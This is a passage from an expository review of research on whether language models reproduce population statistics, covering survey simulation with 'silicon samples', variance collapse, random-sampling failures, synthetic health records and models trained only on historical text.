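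Plečko and colleagues also tried to teach two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the right proportions. They drew 2,500 people from a drug-use survey and had another model write a short story about each one, including the person's age, sex, race, education and drug use. They did the same with a health survey. Taken together, the stories therefore had roughly the right proportions, and they trained the two small models to predict the next word in them.

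The training helped little. Even on single-person questions about drug use, where one would expect the largest benefit, gains were few and modest. On probability questions with one trait, Llama improved on 6 of 10 drug-use tasks and Mistral on 3. With several traits, both models scored 0 on all 33 tasks before and after training. Results for the health survey were mixed, and some scores fell.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a representative corpus will produce a representative model, but the corpus had only 2,500 stories. If the ages were spread evenly over 60 years, each age would have about 40 people, too few for a reliable rate even if the model counted them perfectly. The stories also had a very different format from the multiple-choice questions in the test.

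### Why a model can state a rate without producing it

If a biased coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, a model can state this correctly by writing "70 percent." To simulate a toss, it has to give "heads" a probability of 0.7 and "tails" 0.3. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models repeated a coin's bias correctly when asked but assigned the wrong probabilities to heads and tails when simulating tosses.

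Post-training gives models little reason to get these probabilities right. Suppose a rater gives answer i a reward of r_i and the model produces it with probability p_i. The average reward is

sum over i of p_i × r_i

The average reward is highest when the model always gives the best-rated answer. If raters like "heads" even slightly more than "tails", the reward favours heads every time. If they like both equally, the reward doesn't favour 70 to 30 over any other split. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which limits the effect, but a reward for single answers can't teach a model the right proportions.

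Post-training isn't the whole explanation. Plečko and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on the 94 tasks with several traits. The base models' distributions were already poor, and in every model family the post-trained version did at least as well on average.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) used an international opinion survey to compare the answer distributions that models state with those they generate. Three open models answered as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions, and separately stated what percentage of people there would choose each answer. For 37 percent of questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model was most likely to give.

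Liu and colleagues also measured the spread of answers on a scale from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when all answers are equally common. Real people averaged 0.77. The stated distributions were slightly too flat, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the generated ones were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. The stated percentages matched the survey better mainly because their spread was closer to that of real people's answers. They were no better overall at identifying the most popular answer.

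Evenly spread guesses can match a country's survey answers by chance. When no country was named, one model's stated percentages seemed to match Mongolia better than almost any other country, although its training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly, so an even guess was close. As with the invented patients, the concentrated answers are partly excusable because the prompt asked for a typical respondent.

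Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions:

mixture = w × generated + (1 − w) × stated

The weight w is chosen so that the mixture usually has the same top answer as the generated distribution. Across six models, agreement on the top answer rose from 71.6 to 95.6 percent, but the average distance from real people's answers also rose, from 28.8 to 33.8 percent. The mixture therefore predicts the model's answers better but describes the population slightly less accurately. Using it doesn't change the model, so the answers the model generates are as concentrated as before.

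### Sampling when the figures are in the prompt

When a prompt supplies the figures and a model still doesn't follow them, lack of knowledge can't be the reason. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for random numbers from 15 named distributions. The models produced 1,000 numbers in a single response, then another 1,000 in separate requests that didn't include the earlier ones. A statistical test checked whether the numbers fitted the distribution.

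In single responses, the median model passed the test for one distribution and the best passed for six. In separate requests, ten of the eleven models passed for none. The test is strict. For a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, an error of about 4 points is enough to fail. But in separate requests, seven of the models were off by about 30 points, the error a model makes by always answering heads. When the models wrote all 1,000 results for this coin in one response, the largest error was 16 points.

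A model that can see its earlier numbers can correct an imbalance, but it may correct too much. Hu and colleagues report that models, like people, avoid repeats in random sequences, although real coin tosses often come up the same several times in a row. Longer lists don't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues tested two models with different lengths, and the fit got worse beyond about 1,000 numbers.

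In a more practical task, six models then wrote 1,000 descriptions each of a person wearing a coat, for use with an image generator. Every request included the US Census Bureau's proportions for sex and ethnicity, along with an average height of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The first column shows these targets.

| | Target | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | GPT-OSS |
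|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49.5% | 75.0% | 60.4% | 29.3% | 31.7% | 2.8% | 21.3% |
| White | 57.5% | 41.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 70.5% | 51.3% | 45.0% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 27.1% | 6.5% | 42.9% | 10.3% |
| Black | 12.6% | 24.7% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 15.6% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 33.5% | 28.5% | 4.9% | 17.0% | 4.7% | 29.1% |
| Standard deviation of height | 10 cm | 3.0 cm | 5.6 cm | 3.9 cm | 0.9 cm | 1.5 cm | 3.9 cm |

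Only Llama 3.3 made White people too common, the error that simple sharpening would have caused in every model. GPT-4o described Asian people five times too often and never described Hispanic people. A tendency to write varied descriptions might produce this pattern, but the study doesn't test for it. The errors in height were more consistent, with every model making people too similar. This is called variance collapse, in which generated people differ from one another less than real people do.

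As with invented patients, a program outside the model can choose each person's sex, ethnicity and height instead. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), capable models can also produce fairly good random numbers if they run code or work through a random-number algorithm step by step. This takes a lot of computation when a task needs many draws. The algorithm needs a starting number, called a seed. Programmers often fix the seed so that they can repeat a result, and a model that does the same in separate requests will get the same "random" number each time.

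### Health records for Colorado and Mississippi

Writing a whole dataset is a task between stating a percentage and writing a single description. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write records for adults in Colorado and Mississippi. The researchers named a real telephone health survey and told the models to make the records representative, but supplied no figures. The models wrote 75 records per request, each with 14 characteristics, until they reached the real survey's totals of 6,220 for Colorado and 3,044 for Mississippi.

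Both models correctly made adults in Colorado richer, better educated, more active and healthier than adults in Mississippi, although they slightly exaggerated Colorado's good health. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the generated distributions differed from the real ones. It is 0 for identical distributions and approaches 1 as they become more different. It averaged 0.000 for sex, 0.009 for exercise and 0.010 for age. It was higher for smoking (0.043), heart disease (0.049) and diabetes (0.054), and highest for health insurance (0.129).

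The records GPT-4.1 generated included nobody without health insurance. The study didn't ask the models to state insurance rates, but GPT-4.1 almost certainly learned that some Americans are uninsured. Nearly any given adult is more likely to be insured than not, however, so a model that makes its best guess for one person at a time will leave out the uninsured.

Anderson and colleagues then tested a standard correction. A program adjusted the weight of each generated record until the weighted totals for age, race, sex, income and education matched those the Census Bureau publishes for census tracts, which are areas with a few thousand residents. For GPT-4.1's Mississippi records, this reduced the divergence for smoking from 0.093 to 0.023 and for heart disease from 0.060 to 0.011, but increased it for body mass index from 0.008 to 0.048. The uninsured were still missing because weighting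 can't add records for a group that has none.

The researchers also checked whether the weighted records could identify which tracts have more people in poor health or more people with insurance. The table shows the correlation with independent estimates for each tract.

| | Real survey | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor health, Colorado | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Poor health, Mississippi | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
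| Insurance, Colorado | 0.59 | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| Insurance, Mississippi | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The generated records did about as well as the real survey for health in Mississippi. This result is only partly due to the models, because the census totals already show where older and poorer people live. The models supplied the link between those traits and poor health, which they seem to have learned well. For insurance, they had either learned the corresponding link badly or not used it.

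The estimates of poor health come from a statistical model based on the same telephone survey, so they aren't fully independent of it. The survey is also well known, and its results may be in the language models' training data. Anderson and colleagues conclude that generated records could supplement real surveys but not replace them.

### Does fairness training hide the figures?

Developers train models not to treat people differently because of their sex or race. This could make a model less likely to say that groups differ even when they do, and a test would then underestimate what it has learned. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that some questions require a model to distinguish between groups. For example, the military draft in the United States applies only to men. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods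 of reducing bias may backfire when a difference matters.

Plečko and colleagues looked for this effect in their own results. Most models did slightly worse on the 118 tasks that mention sex or race than on the 51 that don't, but scores were poor on both sets of tasks.

Even this small difference may have another cause. In the study's list, 86 of the 118 tasks that mention sex or race combine several traits, compared with 8 of the other 51. The models generally scored lower on tasks that combine traits, so lower scores are to be expected even if fairness training has no effect. Post-trained models also did at least as well as base models on tasks that nearly all mention sex or race. This is evidence against such an effect, because much fairness training happens in post-training.

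Some models readily state differences between men and women. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports estimates of how likely it is that, of a man and a woman, the man is the pilot. The average estimate was 93 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 87 percent for GPT-4o, and about 77 percent for human participants.

A newer model behaved differently when the question was about discrimination. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) wrote 697 scenarios about hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each describes two people with identical qualifications, one from a privileged group and one from a marginalised group. The researchers asked six models which person was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, which person should get it. The table shows how often the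 models gave the two people different outcomes when their race differed, alone or along with other traits.

| Model | Asked what is likely | Asked what should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 22% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 17% |

The two Claude models usually predicted unequal treatment and recommended equal treatment. GPT-5.5 almost never predicted a difference. Its higher figure in the last column probably comes from the hiring and housing scenarios, where the question about what should happen required the model to choose one person. When forced to choose between identical candidates, all six models tended to pick whoever came first in the prompt, and the main experiment always put the privileged person first. Reversing the order didn't change how the models ranked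 on the gap between their predictions and recommendations.

GPT-5.5 may be leaving out information it has about discrimination, but the study can't establish this because it didn't ask the model for statistics or score whether its predictions were correct. If the privileged person gets the better outcome in 55 percent of cases, "the privileged person" is the best guess, but "about equal" is also a fair description. Bhargava and colleagues accept that declining to predict may sometimes be reasonable caution. A model that always predicts discrimination can also be wrong. In the education scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to predict the better outcome for the marginalised person, contrary to the disparities the researchers based the scenarios on.

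The wording of the prompt also matters. The researchers measured how much more often a model gave equal outcomes when asked what should happen than when asked what was likely. With simplified prompts, removing one word such as "likely" or "should" changed this difference by up to 46 percentage points. A user who wants to know the size of a disparity may therefore get a clearer answer by asking for a percentage than by asking who is likely to be chosen.

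## Simulated survey respondents

Statistical agencies publish tables on insurance and illness, but nobody keeps an official count of opinions. A pollster who wants to know what people think of a new policy has to ask them, and this has become slower and more expensive as fewer people respond. Some researchers and companies now put the questions to a language model instead. The procedure copies an ordinary survey:

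1. Researchers list the people they want to simulate, usually the real respondents to an existing survey, with traits such as age, sex, education and party.
2. They write one person's traits into a prompt and add a survey question with its answer options.
3. They record the option the model picks, or the probability it gives each option.
4. They repeat this for everyone on the list and compare the totals with the real survey.

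Argyle, Busby and colleagues were optimistic about simulated respondents in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the backgrounds of thousands of real Americans and concluded that its answers reflected how people's circumstances and attitudes are related. Researchers often call such a set of answers a silicon sample. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues were more critical in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They compared models' answers to questions from American opinion polls with the answers of many demographic groups. Base models came closest to moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with low incomes. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups they matched worst.

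### Answers that follow the option labels

Part of that pattern may have little to do with opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, without describing a person. The models tended to favour whichever answer had the label A. The researchers illustrate this with a question about whether someone has given birth in the past 12 months:

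| Order of the options | Probability of A | Probability of B | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is yes, B is no | 0.82 | 0.11 | 88% |
| A is no, B is yes | 0.80 | 0.15 | 16% |
| Average of the two | | | 52% |

The last column rescales the two probabilities to sum to one. Averaging over both orders removes the preference for A but leaves yes and no almost equally likely, although most people answer no.

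After this adjustment, the base models spread their answers almost evenly over the options, whatever the survey question. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even spread than to the census. Even GPT-4, which came nearest to the census, was closer to it than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

These even answers most resemble whichever group is most evenly divided, just as the stated percentages happened to match Mongolia. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this against the 2023 results and found that moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with low incomes had real answers closest to an even spread. The over-65s and widowed people were furthest from it in their categories. The match between a model and a group may therefore depend more on the group than on the model or its training text.

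The newest models in this test were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so current ones may depend less on the labels. Shuffling the options is still an easy precaution.

### Too little variety

Adding a description of a person gives the model more information, but the simulated people tend to be too alike. In 2023, political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the profiles of 7,530 Americans from a national election study, including their party and ideology, and had it rate each person's feelings towards various groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings were fairly close to the real ones, but the individual ratings varied too little.

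This matters to anyone who plans a real survey with generated data. In the election study, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one was 7.8 points wider than in 2012, with a standard deviation of 31.4. In the generated answers, it was 12.5 points wider, with a standard deviation of 16.1. To have a 99 percent chance of detecting such a change at the usual level of significance, a survey needs roughly

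n = (4.29 × standard deviation / change)²

respondents. This comes to about 300 people with the real figures and about 30 with the generated ones. A researcher who recruited 30 people would have less than a one in three chance of detecting the real change.

A standard identity shows where the variety can go:

variance of all answers = average variance within groups + variance between group averages

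Suppose age, sex, education and party together explain 20 percent of the variance in an attitude. The other 80 percent is disagreement among people with the same profile. A model that gives every profile its typical answer reproduces only the 20 percent, so the standard deviation of its answers is √0.2, or about 45 percent, of the true value. The traits in most prompts may explain even less. *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (2026) estimates that demographics account for about 1.5 percent of the variance in how similarly people answer.

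Measurements from Turkey fit this account. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) used profiles built from 2,414 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. In three model families, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was between 40 and 56 percent of that of the real answers, and raising the temperature made no difference.

The collapse was worse when the models had to infer people's votes in a past election from their values. The largest party had won 42.6 percent of the vote, but 88.0 percent of the simulated people voted for it. Supporters of two quite different parties had given similar answers about their values, so the profiles did not contain enough information to tell them apart, and the models nearly always predicted the same party.

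Asking a model for a whole group's percentages in one answer, known as a stated distribution, avoids some of this. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared this method with simulating individuals, using GPT-4o mini and 84 policy questions. In 77.3 percent of 1,680 combinations of question and group, the stated percentages were closer to the real answers than those from 20 simulated individuals. But Özkan found that stated distributions overcorrect, with standard deviations 26 to 37 percent too large. The stated percentages for the Turkish election were very accurate, but the result was well known before the models' training ended, so the models may have recalled it.

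### Beliefs that fit together too well

Researchers often use surveys to study how one thing relates to another, such as whether older people are warmer towards immigrants. ChatGPT reproduced such relationships poorly in the 2023 test. The political scientists ran the same regressions on the real and the generated ratings, and 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly. About a third of those had the opposite sign, so the generated data would have reversed the conclusion in roughly one case in seven.

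Simulated respondents also distort the relations between opinions. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. Across 52 questions, it measured what political scientists call constraint, which is how far a person's answer to one question predicts their answers to the others.

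One of their measures is the share of variance that falls on the first principal component, the single scale that captures as much as possible of the variation in all the answers. In the simplest case, where every pair of k questions has the same positive correlation r, the share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The simulated people had much higher constraint than real ones, meaning that their answers to different questions were more strongly correlated. The main scale accounted for too much of the variation in their answers, and weaker patterns that exist among real people were missing. With 52 questions, one scale accounts for 12 percent of the variance if every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.1, and 31 percent if the correlation is 0.3.

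The mechanism that removes variety can also inflate correlations between attitudes. Suppose two attitudes each have a correlation of 0.5 with party, and nothing else connects them. Their correlation with each other is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a model gives every Democrat the typical Democratic answer to both questions, and every Republican the typical Republican answer, the correlation becomes 1, because party now determines both answers. The simulated sample then contains no one who agrees with their party on one issue but not the other.

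Barrie and Cerina have evidence for this explanation. When they adjusted for the traits in the prompts, constraint fell far more for the models than for real people. Those few traits therefore accounted for most of the constraint among the simulated people's opinions. A researcher who used such data to study polarisation would find the public more neatly divided than it is.

### Two results on differences between groups

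Models rely heavily on demographic traits, but two studies from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about whether they are good at telling groups apart.

*Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) uses World Values Survey questions on happiness, political leaning, religious attendance and trust in five countries. The researchers sorted the respondents into as many as 687 small groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. For each group, they compared the real and simulated answers with the earth mover's distance. For a question with K ordered options, it is

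distance = 1/(K − 1) × sum over k from 1 to K − 1 of |real share choosing option k or lower − simulated share choosing option k or lower|

The distance is 0 for identical answers and 1 if all the real people choose one end of the scale and all the simulated ones choose the other. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance.

The researchers compared the models with a rule that ignores every trait and gives each group the survey's average answers. Models were more accurate than this rule in only 7 of 164 test runs. The researchers also scored broader categories, such as women or retired people, separately, using each category's own average as the rule. The models were more accurate in 157 of these 4,440 comparisons, or 3.5 percent.

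A second score, called structure, measures whether groups that give similar answers in the survey also do so in the simulation. It is the rank correlation between the real and simulated distances for all pairs of groups, with negative values set to 0. The median was 0.06. Some models exaggerated the differences between groups, but usually between the wrong groups.

The other study is more favourable. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 400 results for particular groups in recent European opinion surveys. These contained 382 differences from the national figure that were too large to be sampling noise. The Claude models got the direction right for 79.3 to 82.9 percent of these differences, depending on the model and prompt. A statistical model based on each group's usual difference from the national figure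 on earlier questions got 76.8 percent right.

The two studies set their models different problems:

| | da Silva and colleagues | Imam |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A person's traits | The group and the national result |
| What it has to beat | The survey's true average | The national result plus the group's usual departure |
| Main score | Distance from the group's real answers | Share of clear differences with the right direction |
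| Groups | Narrow, with about 39 respondents on average | Mostly broad, such as an age band |
| Models | Mostly open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 |

The national result probably makes the largest difference. As in the test on official statistics, a model can estimate the differences between groups well and still be less accurate than the true average because its overall level is wrong. Suppose 40 percent of a country and 46 percent of its pensioners say yes to a question, and a model relying only on its training data estimates 58 and 66 percent. Its estimate for pensioners is 20 points off, while using the national average for them would be only 6 points off. If the model starts from the true 40 percent and adds its estimated 8-point difference, it gets 48 percent, which is only 2 points off.

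OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the only current commercial model in *Population Fidelity*, seems to have had this problem with religious attendance. The study takes the cube root of the product of accuracy, structure and a score for the amount of variation between groups, which gave Terra 0.726. Since no model's accuracy was above 0.833 when it gave full answers to this question, Terra's structure score must have been at least 0.46, far above the median. Yet Terra was less accurate than the survey average on this question and the other three. It had learned a good deal about which groups resemble each other but got the overall level or the size of the differences wrong.

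Imam's figures for distance support the same explanation. On 2,145 results from newer surveys, Claude models given the national figure had an average error of about 3.7 to 3.9 percent of answers, compared with 5.1 percent for the national figure alone. Most of these questions had been asked in earlier years, though, and carrying forward each group's last known gap gave an error of 4.1 percent.

The choice of measure also affects the results. The Claude models answered in whole percentages and, for 14 to 20 percent of the differences, gave exactly the national figure. Imam counts these as half right, the same as guessing. Counting them as wrong would lower the models' scores by 7 to 10 points and put both slightly below the statistical model, so the results show at most that they did about as well. The study also counts only differences that are clearly real, whereas survey results for a group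 of 39 people are noisy. If opinion is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, the result for such a group will typically be 8 points off by chance, which lowers structure scores even for a model that predicts the true opinions exactly.

Model strength must explain some of the remaining gap, but nobody has measured how much. Only 4 of the 148 runs behind the 4,440 comparisons used Terra, and 96 used small models that the researchers had fine-tuned towards German or Mexican answers. Imam does not name the surveys, so others cannot repeat the test exactly. Imam also founded the company that sells a rival to the Claude models, but that interest gives no reason to exaggerate Claude's scores. Running one strong model on the same groups with and without the national average would settle most of the question.

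### Agreement with individuals

Researchers can also score a simulation by how often the model gives the same answer as each real respondent. This score can improve even as the simulation becomes less accurate about the group as a whole.

In a sample of 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, 70 percent of the Democrats and 30 percent of the Republicans answer yes to a question, 54 people in all. One simulation draws each person's answer at random, using their party's rate of yes answers. Another assigns yes to every Democrat and no to every Republican.

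| | Matches the real person | Kappa | Says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws at the right rates | 58% | 0.15 | 54% |
| Typical answer for each party | 70% | 0.39 | 60% |

The second simulation matches more individuals but gives the wrong total and leaves out every dissenter. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. In the version used for ordered answers,

κ = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error after shuffling the predictions among the people)

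so a simulation that gives everyone the same answer scores 0.

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, looked for such conflicts. Three models predicted how 340 Americans had answered two questions, one on whether vaccines are safe and one on their confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. The researchers varied whether the prompt was casual or formal and where in the profile the person's party appeared.

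For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the oversight question, the formal prompts raised kappa by 0.046 on average, but they also moved the overall distribution 0.036 further from the real one, from a starting distance of 0.37. The cause was different from the one in the example. Claude's squared error rose slightly, but its predictions became more spread out, so the error after shuffling rose more. Kappa can therefore rise even when the predictions are no closer to people's real answers.

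This conflict was an exception, since 15 of the 17 statistically clear changes to the distribution across all the comparisons were improvements. The same formal wording brought the distributions of GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash closer to the real answers. A prompt that researchers have checked on one model may still distort another model's answers, and researchers would not detect the distortion from agreement scores alone.

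The models' starting errors also varied widely. On vaccine safety, 70 percent of the real respondents agreed that vaccines are safe, 26 percent were neutral and 4 percent disagreed. All of GPT-5.4 mini's simulated respondents agreed, while 34 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's disagreed. The variance of Claude's answers was 64 percent too high, so variance collapse is common but not universal. No model gave the neutral answer for more than 5 percent of people. Huang and Lee suggest that some people choose it because they have no opinion, whereas a model infers a position from every profile. All three models were also less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats on this question.

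A standard statistical model using the same six traits had a higher kappa than the language models in four of six comparisons. It had an advantage because it learned from other respondents' answers to the same question.

### Longer descriptions

Researchers can collect more information about people when demographic profiles are not enough. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives and views for roughly two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and repeated them two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

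| Source of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Model with a paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Model with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

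People do not always repeat their own answers, so 79.5 percent is a more realistic target than 100. When given demographic traits, one of the strongest current models closed only about a twentieth of the gap between guessing the most common answer and reaching that target. When given the interview and survey together, it closed two thirds of the gap. Because the model was the same throughout, this is good evidence that the weakness lies largely in the profiles.

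The longer descriptions also reduced the distortions. Using the interview and survey answers closed 57 percent of the gap in variance between the demographic simulation and real people, and 64 percent of the gap in how much of the variance fell on a single scale. Predictions of how people would behave in games with real money did not improve, and the simulated players remained too rational.

The method's obvious drawback is that researchers who interview a person for two hours could also ask the survey question during the interview. The interviews are worthwhile only if researchers reuse them for many later questions, and people's opinions may have changed by then.

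### Correcting the total with real answers

A cheaper remedy leaves the simulated people as they are and corrects only the final figure. Researchers put the question to a small random sample of real people, find out how far the model is off for them, and adjust the result for everyone else. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this with about 100 real answers per question. The formula is

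estimate = λ × (model's average for everyone) + average over the real sample of (real answer − λ × model's answer for that person)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the model. Suppose the model's average for 10,000 people is 4.4 on a six-point scale. For the 100 people in the real sample, it predicts an average of 4.3, but their actual average is 3.1. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4.4 + (3.1 − 4.3), or 3.2. The model's error of 1.2 points cancels out, leaving only a 0.1-point correction because the sample happened to include people who score a little lower than average. With λ = 0, the model is not used, and the estimate is the sample average, 3.1.

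The tests used three American survey questions, on calories eaten in a day, living standards and the Supreme Court. Four ways of generating answers, two of which involved fine-tuning, gave average errors of 35 to 86 percent of the true figure. A crude baseline that used the previous day's calories and random answers to the other two questions was off by 24 percent. After correction, the four methods had average errors of 2.8 to 5.4 percent, with three below 5 percent.

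Most of this improvement comes from the 100 people. A random sample is unbiased with or without a model. If answers to the living standards question have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of 100 of them will typically miss the true figure of 3.16 by 0.12, or about 4 percent. The procedure set λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and the average values were only 0.05 to 0.3, so the model had little influence on the estimate.

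What the model adds is precision, and there is a limit to how much. When the model has answered for a very large number of people and λ has its best value, the variance of the estimate is

variance of the real answers × (1 − r²) / n

where n is the number of real answers and r is the correlation between the model's predictions and what people really say. The n answers are then worth n / (1 − r²). A correlation of 0.2 makes 100 answers worth 104, and doubling their value takes a correlation of 0.71. The largest gain that Krsteski and colleagues report is 14 percent, for the question about calories, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Most gains were below 7 percent. Their models were small, and a better one with fuller profiles should help more.

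Real answers are more useful for correction than for fine-tuning. When the researchers divided 1,000 real answers between the two, the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. The two sets have to be separate because a model's error is misleadingly small on people whose answers were used to fine-tune it.

The correction applies only to the figure it targets. In the calorie survey, a single adjustment for the whole population reduced the error for six of the seven groups the researchers checked, but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. The individual simulated answers stay as biased as before, so the correction doesn't help a researcher who studies relations between them. The sample also has to be random. If the people who respond differ from those who don't, as in the large vaccination surveys during the pandemic, the correction carries their bias into the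 estimate.

Researchers still have to survey people on each new question, because a model's error on one question does little to predict its error on the next. Among these three questions, the simplest method, which used only demographic traits, was off by 88 percent on one and 31 percent on another. Simulated respondents therefore can't be used for their most attractive purpose, learning what people think without asking them.

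Imam tried a partial substitute that uses real answers to other questions from the same survey. A program tests the model's adjustments for groups on half of the questions. If they improve on a known reference figure, the program uses them on the other half, and otherwise it uses the reference figure. In a test with an early version of the company's own model, the program kept the full benefit of the adjustments on opinion surveys. On a transport operator's survey, where the adjustments made the estimates worse, it went back to the reference figure 98 percent of the time. The method can prevent some bad estimates, but it needs the survey's past results, and someone still has to obtain a trustworthy overall figure for the new question.

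## Models trained only on historical text

Researchers cannot correct a simulation of the people of 1850 by surveying a small sample of them. A modern model is also a poor substitute for those people, because its training text describes later events. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that such a model can bring later knowledge, assumptions and style into a historical setting, however carefully it is prompted. In principle, researchers can avoid this by training a model only on historical text.

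Several groups have now trained models only on historical text, and these models are an unusually clean test of how a corpus shapes a model's picture of society. The developers of most historical models list their sources, and some have released the full text. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI could check how often GPT-4 Turbo's training text mentions Muslim weddings in India. A historical corpus is also closed, since people today can't add to what was written in 1875, and clearly only a minority of the people alive at the time wrote it.

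### Five models and their cut-off dates

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Dates of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Up to 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens in English | 1700–1913 |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words in English | 1800–1875 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47, 107 or 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens in Polish | 1800–1918 |
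| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens in English | Up to 1930 |

Economic historians in Zurich and Cologne built several versions of Ranke-4B, each with a different cut-off date. They plan to let only researchers use it, according to SourcePulse's *history-llms by DGoettlich*. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text stops just before the First World War. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) chose 1875 as the cut-off in *TIMECAPSULE* because it precedes the telephone, practical electric lighting and the petrol car. Kocur (2026) trained the three Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* on one rented graphics card for about $104.

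Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. Luo and colleagues asked several of these models about events from Wikipedia's timelines. The best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and correct details for 6.2 percent of the events before its cut-off and 0.1 percent of those after it. The second figure is low partly because the model has poor recall in general. Luo and colleagues traced one correct answer, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a catalogue that can date later volumes of a long-running series by the year the series began.

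Modern language models also influenced the chat version of Talkie-1930. In post-training, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged Talkie's answers, according to the developers' account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The developers then fine-tuned Talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

Kocur's Polish models show how a model writes about later events when its cut-off has kept later text out of the training data. When prompted about the fall of the Berlin Wall, the largest model gave the year 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and wrote about a union of dynasties.

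### Who wrote the text, and whom it mentions

Institutional Books, a collection of books from Harvard Library, supplies 97.68 percent of TypewriterLM's training text. The collection is biased towards American publications. Records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, contain the words of many ordinary people but supply only 0.07 percent of the text.

More than a third of TimeCapsule's 136,302 documents are parliamentary or legal, and another sixth are periodicals. The corpus has 218 million masculine pronouns and 43.7 million feminine ones, a ratio of 4.99 to 1. Women were about half the population, so by this measure men have about five times the selection weight of women. The ratio is only a rough guide to how often the text mentions men, because writers of the time also used "he" for people in general, particularly in legal documents.

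India appears more often in TimeCapsule's text than Ireland, Scotland or Italy. Grigorian and Yaghoobian note that distant territories appear mainly as places to govern, trade with, convert or fight over. A model trained on this text could mention India often and still have learned from very little that Indians wrote.

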